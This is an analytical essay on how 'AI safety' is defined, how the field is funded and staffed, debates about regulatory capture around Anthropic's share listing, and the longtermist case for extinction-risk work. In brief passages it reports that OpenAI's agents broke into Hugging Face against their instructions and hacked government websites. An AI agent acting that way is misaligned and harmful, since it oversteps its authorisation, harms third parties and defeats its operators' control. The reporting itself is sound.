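Harding and Kirk-Giannini would reject this even under another name, since they say their arguments apply to any discipline limited to existential risks from advanced AI. The disagreement is about whether AI harms share causes and remedies. In the food example, salmonella and low wages have different causes and remedies, so separate specialists make sense. Hate speech and bomb instructions have a common cause, so it makes sense for the same people to study both. But not every pair of AI harms is so closely related,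 and raising the pay of people who label data would do nothing to stop a model from deceiving its operators.

Other critics object that the word "harm" is too narrow. A government could replace its benefits officers with software that makes no errors and never discriminates, even though nobody voted for the change and nobody is allowed to ask for reasons. It might be hard to name anyone the software has made worse off, yet many people would say something is wrong.

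Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept the point and use it to show that the Safety Conception isn't trivially broad. They say much work on power and legitimacy falls outside AI safety because it doesn't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. They also exclude transparency valued for its own sake, accountability meant to bring justice to people already harmed, and research on how AI could help people flourish. AI safety research also usually assumes that some outcome is harmful and can be measured, so a scholar who disputes whether "fairness" is measurable is often working outside the field.

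They are not quite consistent about power. Early in the paper they list private concentration of power and resources among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety under their definition, but a few pages later they say that questions of power are not naturally questions about harm. Perhaps they mean that AI safety includes the damage that concentrated power does, but not the question of who is entitled to that power. On that reading, even the broad conception leaves out much of what AI ethics researchers care about most. It also doesn't address Chen's warning to campaigners about accepting the word "safety" at all.

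### Safety as a property of a whole system

People also disagree about what kind of thing can be safe. Many technical papers treat safety as a property of a model. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thinks only a whole system can have it, drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the engineering discipline called system safety. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes AI systems as sociotechnical, meaning that they consist of software together with the people and institutions around it. On this view, safety is an *emergent* property, arising from how the parts interact, so nobody can establish it by inspecting a single part. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also stresses.

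Reliability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives an example of each case. Weather models are sometimes wrong, but flying is safe anyway because crews get new measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. Accurate facial recognition, on the other hand, can help someone persecute a minority. Dobbe was replying to the first *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025, whose glossary defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs. He objected that this definition mainly covered a model's outputs, although he thought its mention of "nefarious purposes" left room for a broader one.

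*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) challenges the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems* as a case where a system produces harmful results that its designer didn't expect. Two car crashes illustrate the disagreement. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Florida and killed its driver because its software couldn't tell the white side of a lorry from the sky.

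Raji and Dobbe argue that such failures were to be expected, since both companies were in effect testing their products in public. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined why nothing else prevented the deaths. Uber's managers could review recordings of their test drivers but rarely did, and the board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have overridden the car but relied on it too much, and the car's design let him stop paying attention for long periods. Better vision software might have prevented both crashes, but a manager who watched the recordings might also have prevented Uber's, and a researcher who studied only the software would probably miss that.

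The same method can deal with discrimination. Dobbe applies it to a scandal in the Netherlands, where officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a system that sorted people by risk. In system safety, anyone or anything that controls a process must meet four conditions, and Dobbe thinks that the Dutch system failed each of them:

- It needs goals that include safety constraints. The Dutch system had no safeguards.
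- It must be able to affect the process. The system did inform decisions about families, which made the other failures dangerous.
- It must be able to observe what is going on. The system relied on illegitimate inputs.
- It needs a model of the process. Nothing in the system represented what a false accusation would do to a family, and some families lost their homes.

Strictly, the second of these is a condition the system met, and Dobbe's complaint is about how officials used that ability. But the analysis shows that an engineer can treat a false accusation as a hazard in the same sense as a faulty brake, without broadening the meaning of "safety".

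*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) brought this approach into the public debate. Lazar and Nelson noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current systems. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and potential dangers. In November 2023 Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, helped to organise a meeting at Stanford between AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. Its purpose, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), was to help AI safety reduce both present and future harms. Lazar and Nelson were therefore concerned about future harms too, and their disagreement with the technical agenda was at least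 as much about method as about which harms matter.

The sociotechnical definition doesn't specify which harms count. Safety engineers begin with a list of "losses" that a system must avoid, and somebody has to decide whether it includes unfair arrests, human extinction or both. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes that citizens and everyone else affected should take part in deciding, with formal channels for dissent. Raji and Dobbe agree that a small group of developers shouldn't decide alone. This makes the definition partly political, which its supporters regard as honest, but it may be less helpful to a company that wants to know quickly whether its product is safe.

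The definitions also differ on how much risk is acceptable. According to Wang, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights took a sociotechnical approach, under which safety means keeping risk within an acceptable limit in normal operation. Leveson defines a hazard as a state that leads to an accident under the worst conditions, and Dobbe warns against reducing safety to low probabilities. A hiring tool with acceptable risk in normal operation could still reach a state that Leveson would call a hazard.

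Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because nobody can list the settings in which people will use a general-purpose system such as a chatbot. He recommends simpler software where lives are at stake. On his view, most tests of a model on its own would not measure safety, although he allows that some outputs may be so dangerous that people should reconsider using the model at all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead doubt that traditional safety engineering has any precedent for an autonomous AI agent that pursues its own goals.

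### Safety and security

In other industries, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and "security" means protection from attackers. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) argue that AI researchers should make the same distinction. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

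They explain why the difference matters with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line with a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. If Bob receives *m*′ and CRC(*m*′) differs from *S*, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. The checksum doesn't protect him from Eve, who can alter the message on purpose and calculate a new checksum to match. Alice therefore uses a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that Eve lacks. Alice needs different tools against noise and Eve even though both can do the same damage.

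Lin and colleagues classify both bias and extinction as safety problems, bias because nobody intends it. They classify prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model hostile instructions, as a security problem. Their definitions therefore put the two sides of the dispute over "AI safety" in one field and the people who try to break chatbots in another.

Some harms fit neither definition well. If a terrorist asks a model for help with a pathogen and it simply answers, the terrorist intends harm but hasn't attacked the model. Lin and colleagues recognise the difficulty and say misuse often lies where safety and security meet. The persecutor with accurate facial recognition is a harder case, because the harm is intentional but nobody has attacked the software, which works as its owner intended.

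Autonomous agents further blur the line between safety and security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 against their instructions, the incident was a safety failure for OpenAI, which didn't intend the harm, and a security failure for Hugging Face, which was under attack. Britain's government had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but an incident like this would concern the institute under either name.

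### Safety as the opposite of ethics

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) sets out to describe how two research communities already divide the work, without trying to change that division. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who sympathises mostly with the safety side, writes that AI safety focuses mainly on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, or in short, existential risk. AI ethics tends to focus on issues raised by present technology, including bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use.

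He calls this mostly a difference of emphasis. The boundary is not obvious to newcomers. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety, said in 2022 that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms.

Häggström has also dropped the labels "near-term" and "long-term", because by 2024 many experts expected that AI could challenge human control within ten years. His own contrast, between AI taking control from humanity and the injustices that AI ethics usually studies, leaves out harms such as a criminal using today's AI to attack a power station.

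Technical researchers have defined AI safety much more broadly. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, divide it into three layers. "Trustworthy AI" covers reliability and resistance to attack, and "Responsible AI" covers fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. "Ecosystemic Safe AI" covers alignment, disinformation and misuse. Their definition includes nearly every harm that Häggström assigns to AI ethics. But they describe the field as developing the science and tools to specify, test and evaluate AI systems, which is a narrower view of its methods than of the harms it addresses.

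More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limit the report to general-purpose AI and to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They note that this scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Their reasons are that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, cover the broader concerns.

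The 2026 report is nevertheless far from the Catastrophic Conception. Besides biological weapons and loss of control, it covers scams, sexual images of people who didn't consent, job losses and the small share of users who become lonelier with AI companions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of these harms are already well documented, so neither the size of a harm nor uncertainty about it fully explains the choice of topics. Bias is as real as fraud, and new models can discriminate too. The topics differ chiefly in whether improving capabilities make the problem new or worse, and people can disagree about that for each one. Alondra Nelson was among the report's senior advisers, although its disclaimer warns against attributing its views to any of them.

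### Six projects

The table applies these definitions to six imaginary projects. Most of the verdicts are inferences from how each definition is worded.

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception | System safety (Dobbe) | Safety or security (Lin and colleagues) | Safety or ethics (Häggström) | 2026 report (Bengio and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
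| Bias audit of hiring software | Yes | No | Depends on method | Yes, if it covers how recruiters use the scores | Safety | Ethics | Out |
| Jailbreak test of a chatbot | Yes | Only for catastrophic content | Yes | Partly | Security | Unclear | In |
| Bioweapon evaluation of a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Probably safety | In |
| Theoretical paper on power-seeking | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly | Safety | Safety | In |
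| Study of data workers' conditions | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes | Neither | Ethics | Probably out |
| Analysis of a self-driving crash | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Safety, unless someone hacked the car | Unclear | Probably out |

Only the Safety Conception accepts all six, and no project gets a plain yes in every column.

A jailbreak test tries to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the test could count as AI safety work if the tester asks how to make nerve gas but not if the tester asks for racist jokes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to this kind of arbitrary line. Lin and colleagues would leave both versions to security researchers. Dobbe would say the test measures how reliable one component is, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on who is using the chatbot and what they can do with the answer.

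The bioweapon evaluation comes closest to general acceptance. Lin and colleagues do not clearly account for a user who means harm without attacking the AI system. Häggström's description centres on AI that takes control, whereas here a human stays in control. But an engineered pandemic could still threaten humanity, so his shorter formula about existential risk would probably include it.

The competing definitions classify the power-seeking paper and the study of data workers in nearly opposite ways. The power-seeking paper is about what almost any intelligent agent would have reason to do, which makes it central for people who fear extinction, but it describes no actual system that an engineer could check for hazards. The study of data workers might describe people who label violent images for low pay. Raji and Dobbe count such exploitation among the harms of producing AI, and the Safety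 Conception covers it because its definition includes the word "development". Lin and colleagues define safety by how a system behaves, and a system may behave perfectly well even if exploited workers helped build it.

Most people outside the field would call the crash a safety problem. It is too small to count under the Catastrophic Conception, and Häggström doesn't mention it under either heading. The 2026 report probably leaves it out because software built only to drive a car isn't general-purpose AI.

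Under Dobbe's definition, a system can pass a bias audit and still be unsafe if the auditor checks only the software's outputs. Dobbe discusses software that predicts crime. Engineers can adjust its outputs until they satisfy a mathematical test of fairness, but if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will go on making more arrests there, and those arrests will be used to train the next version.

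## Who funds and staffs AI safety organisations, and does that explain their priorities?

An organisation's funders and staff choose its projects from those that fit its definition of "AI safety". Critics say that many of these people come from effective altruism, which is well documented. Their conclusion that the field therefore serves longtermist aims is much harder to establish.

### A study of the community

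In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the people in the AI safety community and the social, intellectual and organisational practices that built it and keep it going. They call this community an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of humanity. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers in the evenings. Eventually the student notices that one community has influenced most of these decisions and increasingly influences politicians and journalists too. Ahmed and colleagues say real careers look much like this.

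They analysed four places where the community does its work:

- Online forums and career advice, which draw people in and point them towards jobs.
- Forecasting of how AI will develop.
- Research papers on AI safety.
- Prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping communities have merged into one, whose founding ideas come from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They expect this community to keep influencing the worldwide debate because its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

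Some insiders describe the recruiting in similar terms, though more cheerfully. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* jokes about a "pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who recruits two people like themselves has doubled their impact. But if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result.

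A study like this can show how an idea gets from a forum to a research agenda, but not how many members of a company's safety team believe it, because Ahmed and colleagues looked at places where committed members gather. They also picked out the community partly by its interest in longtermism and existential risk, so its members would be expected to share that interest. They chose not to explore parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, which makes it hard to tell which of the four practices are unusual. Wang later cited the study when describing a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. Showing that the culture has this effect would require evidence from the research and the policies themselves.

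The study appeared in a special issue whose contributors were generally critical of the AI industry and its ideologies. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* lists Torres among them. Ahmed has since put more weight on another motive, American fear that China will build AGI first. In the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she says this fear drives much of the sense of urgency that the community keeps reproducing. If she is right, longtermism is only part of the explanation, since many people fear China without having any view about the distant future.

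### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a major funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation gives these totals:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
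|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | More than $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to the AI portfolio, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient's total giving in 2025 at around $1 billion, so AI safety received roughly a third. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that donors other than Good Ventures, a married couple's foundation, supplied over $200 million that year, so roughly four-fifths of the total came from the couple.

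Other funders with similar interests are smaller. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, according to the bulletin, more than double its figure for 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also invested in Anthropic. These totals exclude the safety teams that AI companies pay for themselves. In July 2017, OpenAI's safety team had only two people, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third about to start, according to Amodei.

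The FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, lasted less than a year and shut down in 2022 when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues say its grants strengthened the effective altruist and longtermist communities, but they also found the AI safety community still thriving two years later. Its agenda evidently didn't depend on that one fund. It may still have depended on funders of that kind, since Open Philanthropy had the same interests and lasted longer.

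Individual organisations can depend heavily on a single donor. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the nonprofit research group's announcement of its 2025 income, names several supporters, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a grant of $28,675,000 over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended for the group in September 2025. If FAR.AI counted the whole grant in its total, Open Philanthropy could account for as much as 95% of that income.

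### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. Horizon replied that it didn't dictate its fellows' policy work.

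Both accounts could be accurate. A fellow takes instructions from the office she works in, but nobody needs to tell her what to think if the programme mostly attracts people who already think it. An office with no other AI specialist may rely heavily on her advice. Finding out whether the fellows changed anything would require comparing the bills and hearings of offices that had them with those of similar offices that didn't.

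Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, looked for signs of the community's influence in the roadmap that a bipartisan group of senators published in May 2024. He took its section "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" as evidence of the community's political relevance. But most of the headlines were about the roadmap's support for innovation, and the senators could have recognised that a new technology has risks without advice from longtermists.

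The network was still small in the summer of 2026. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington, dominated by one narrow strand of tactical thinking. He wants more safety money in politics, spread across more groups. He also calls American AI policy "a mess", with executive orders announced, delayed, reversed and then ignored. This disorder is some evidence that longtermist donors had not taken control of the policy.

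### The Anthropic share listing

Anthropic's stock market listing in autumn 2026 made this argument much more urgent, because the company's founders and staff may soon give away far more than any existing funder. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the seven co-founders have promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Coefficient has directed just over $8 billion since 2014, to all its causes. Counting separately, UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that combines three sources:

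- About $80 billion in shares for the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.
- About $23 billion that employees may have pledged.
- About $53 billion that the company may add to match those pledges.

All of this depends on the share price and on people keeping their promises. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

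Critics and supporters both expect effective altruism to benefit from Anthropic's IPO. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns of billions flowing into a movement that Torres considers a dangerous cult. Much of Torres's case is about the movement's conduct. Effective altruists promoted Bankman-Fried as a man of simple tastes while he was living in a $35 million penthouse, and an organisation close to the movement's leadership bought a mansion in Oxfordshire. These are reasons to distrust the movement with money, but they give little indication of whether it would spend the money on longtermist projects.

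TechCrunch's interviews also suggested that much of the money would go to groups associated with effective altruism and AI safety. But effective altruism and AI safety are different causes, and many effective altruists give to neither AI nor the far future. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save and improve lives, to $1 billion, about what it expects to commit to AI safety this year. Woo notes in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, and expects gifts to neglected causes such as wild animals. The first commitment from Anthropic's own fund was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, a subject people concerned with present harms have raised for years. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that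 Dario Amodei and his sister and co-founder Daniela have distanced themselves from effective altruism.

Money that arrives in 2027 also can't explain priorities that AI safety organisations had settled on by 2020. The better reason to worry about it is that organisations that evaluate or criticise Anthropic may come to depend on donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price. That would be a problem whether or not the donors were longtermists. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, but the amount the nonprofit can give away presumably still depends on how well the company does.

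### What would it mean to serve longtermist interests?

The accusation is too vague to test as it stands. It could mean at least three things:

- Longtermist funders choose what AI safety organisations work on.
- The staff are longtermists and choose their work for that reason.
- The work does more for longtermist aims than for anybody else's.

A weak form of the claim about funders has the best support. Open Philanthropy's grant to FAR.AI was for a larger technical team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team. The grant description doesn't prescribe any findings. But a funder that can nearly triple its spending in a year has much control over which existing agendas grow. It can exercise that control by picking applicants who already agree with it, without giving anyone orders.

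Comparing funders would help to show whether their *philosophy* matters. When Singapore's government paid for safety testing, the testers looked for stereotypes and later for data leaks, which suggests that a different funder does produce different work. Britain's AI Safety Institute also ran on public money, but it is a poor comparison because its founding research director had already written about existential risk. The ideal comparison would be organisations that changed their agenda after gaining or losing a longtermist donor.

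Much of the evidence about staff concerns their social ties, but Amodei's early involvement with effective altruism doesn't show what an engineer hired last year believes. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with safety experts published by FAR.AI, asked which research would do most to reduce existential risk and found the field more divided than outsiders tend to assume. But people can want to reduce that risk for the sake of their children, their country or the next billion years, and their preferred research doesn't show which of these motivates them.

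People who work in AI safety often object that many of their colleagues aren't longtermists. This is plausible, given that people like Evan Hubinger expect the danger within ten years, but both the accusation and the objection need a count of how many staff are longtermists. A useful survey would ask staff whether they would do the same job if they cared only about people alive today. If nearly all said yes, longtermism could still have brought some of them into the field, but it wouldn't be needed to explain why they stay.

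Another insider concedes part of the critics' case. *The current AI strategic landscape*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people working on AI safety increasingly worry about social problems that they "traditionally ignored or downplayed in favor of existential risks". Longtermism could explain the earlier neglect, but so could a belief that AI was likely to kill everyone.

The claim about outputs is the weakest. Much of what longtermist donors fund, including Coefficient's biosecurity grants, is also useful to people who don't share their concern for the far future. A longtermist may value pandemic prevention because an engineered virus could end civilisation, but a better vaccine also protects a 70-year-old this winter.

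Only work at the edges of the portfolio might distinguish the two motives. Longview's account of its 2025 grants, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, mentions "digital sentience", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences. Concern about a future full of digital minds would explain paying for that, while fear for people now alive would not. But a funder could also be worried about systems that companies are running today. The same account lists advocacy on US policy and mechanisms in computer hardware, neither of which requires longtermism.

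Longtermist donors have therefore had a large influence on how much AI safety work exists and who does it. The evidence that they steered it away from what other people would want is weak. It would be stronger if the organisations they fund regularly turned down projects that protect people now in favour of projects that only longtermists would value.

### Do warnings of extinction serve AI companies?

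Other critics think warnings that AI could destroy humanity benefit Anthropic and OpenAI. They suggest that the warnings advertise the companies' products by making them seem impressive, or that they draw attention away from embarrassing subjects. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes the second argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), citing military AI systems, which "are already used to kill people". Breakthrough Journal mentions a further suspicion, that a slowdown would let the companies spend less on a race nobody can win.

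The most serious version of this criticism is about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, accuses executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion column in Townhall, draws a parallel with the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier (major airline).

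The economic argument is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If an annual safety audit costs $2 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $4 million would spend half. Legal liability for damage, by contrast, generally increases with a company's size, because more customers bring more claims. Townhall notes that Amodei, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", asks Congress to require audits and transparency but doesn't mention liability.

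Townhall is less convincing about a federal approval process that would apply only to models above a certain size. Such a threshold could exempt start-ups, but it would hurt a rival that also builds large models, such as Meta, whose open models Townhall considers the main target.

The timing looks convenient. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla report estimating that freely downloadable models were only a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. Many of these cheaper models are Chinese, and OpenAI reportedly supports a bill to restrict China's access to advanced chips. But the idea that AI companies need government protection from competitors to survive doesn't fit Anthropic very well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company filed before selling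 shares, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the AI companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but he objects that the companies have a conflict of interest. A chief executive who sincerely fears AI will still find it easier to believe in safety rules that his own company can afford.

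This is the strongest form of the charge because it leads to a specific prediction, that companies will favour rules whose details they control. Conrad Stosz, who previously led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), told the Associated Press that the companies are proposing to set their own audit criteria and choose their own evaluators, rather than calling for more oversight by CAISI, which is equipped to provide it. Stosz now works for Transluce, a lab that does such evaluations, so he has an interest too. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

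Some people who fear extinction are just as suspicious of the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and advised Jacob Coxon before his resignation, thinks the companies' proposals are a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to restrain them. In his view, the companies want to seem responsive to the danger without governments taking it seriously enough to restrain them.

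### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander has written about AI risk for years. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), he says the cynics' stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture are all "clearly false", and gives three reasons.

One argument that money doesn't explain concern about AI risk is that experts outside the AI companies are just as worried as those inside. The evidence offered includes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, and the examples of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. It also includes people who left companies to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried.

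Alexander's evidence refutes the idea that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't quite show that insiders and outsiders are equally concerned. He compares a survey of mostly academic researchers with individual stories, and gives no matching figure for company staff. He also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, though a few lines earlier he says that Hinton quit his job at Google. Hinton is more independent now that he has resigned, but he formed his views while he worked there.

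Townhall would add that some of the outsiders have ties to the funders. Coxon held a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, and the first three accounts to spread his resignation post belonged to people who run groups with money from Tallinn's fund. These links are relevant, but they can't explain the opinions of hundreds of academics.

Alexander also argues that company leaders said the same things before they had companies. His best evidence is a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to handle the risk from superintelligence. Amodei didn't work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried on a podcast about an arms race and hoped that organisations developing AI could learn to cooperate. That year, on Amodei's initiative, OpenAI hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who sketched a coalition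 of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO.

This history makes it hard to believe that Amodei made up his fears for the share sale, or that he proposed a slowdown to save money on computers, since he wanted cooperation years before the companies were spending such sums. But his sincerity doesn't settle the matter, because a company can employ sincere people, even at the top, and still do what makes money. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the coalition proposal by asking how the company could raise more money. According to Alexander, Brockman's faction usually won.

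His remaining reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. The advertising theory does look weak. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's share filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, whereas a company that used doom to attract investors would presumably emphasise it. Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies, Anthropic in particular, discourage current employees from discussing the subject, so the most worried often resign in order to talk about it.

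Both observations fit better with a company that finds the subject awkward than with one that invented it as a sales pitch, but they have other possible explanations. Lawyers write share filings cautiously, and a company might want its chief executive to talk about extinction while its engineers keep quiet.

A plan to capture regulators would have been an odd choice in the autumn of 2026, when President Trump was calling the talk of risks to humanity a "hoax", but capture can happen without a plan. Economists have long noticed that sincere campaigners and self-interested businesses can support the same law, as when preachers and bootleggers both wanted bars closed on Sundays. Alexander refutes the claim that the companies are pretending, but von Thun never made that claim.

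Von Thun's worry depends on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what they may publish. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says that METR, the evaluation group Amodei suggested, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Transluce has worked with OpenAI but still revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Amodei's proposal would give evaluators desks, badges and laptops inside the companies. Stosz says it is still unclear whether evaluators who accept them could both investigate thoroughly and stay independent.

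## Does concern about extinction from AI depend on longtermism?

Someone could fear extinction from AI because it would kill everyone now alive, or because trillions of later people would never exist. Only the second reason is longtermist. The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction, quoted in Goudarzi (2023), is compatible with both reasons because it doesn't mention future generations. Critics suspect that longtermism matters anyway, because it can make even a tiny danger seem more important than anything else.

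### The longtermist argument

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed 10¹³ stars with about 10 billion people around each, or 10²³ people in total. Every second of delay in settling those stars would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

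Bostrom concluded from these figures that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put reducing existential risk first, even though the figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes very little of what is available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

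Greaves and MacAskill made the argument more precise in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They consider the most important decisions people face today, such as where to give money and which career to choose. In those decisions, they argue, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (starting perhaps 100 years from now), and does much more good there than in the near future.

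They use three estimates of how many future people to expect. The main one is 10²⁴. The smallest is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, which assumes 10 billion lives per century for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts. It also assumes that humanity stays on Earth and that there are no digital minds. Such numbers matter only if some effects of present actions don't fade with time. Extinction is permanent, so anything that changes its probability affects everything that comes afterwards.

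Greaves and MacAskill then compare the value of different causes. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. Spending $1 billion would therefore lower the risk by one in 100,000. If 100 trillion people are still to come, each $100 is as valuable as saving 100 lives.

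On that estimate of the future, further spending on asteroid detection would save 0.00003 lives per $100 and pandemic preparation 0.02, both fewer than the nets. Of the three causes, only AI still supports their conclusion, and they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a donor can fund one of two programmes that cost the same. One is certain to save 100,000 lives now, and the other lowers the chance of extinction. The expected benefit of the second is the reduction in that chance multiplied by the number of people whose lives depend on avoiding extinction. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

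| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting 8.2 billion living people | Expected lives saved, counting 100 trillion future people as well |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 8.2 million | About 100 billion |
| One in 100,000 | 82,000 | About 1 billion |
| One in a million | 8,200 | About 100 million |
| One in 10 billion | Fewer than 1 | About 10,000 |

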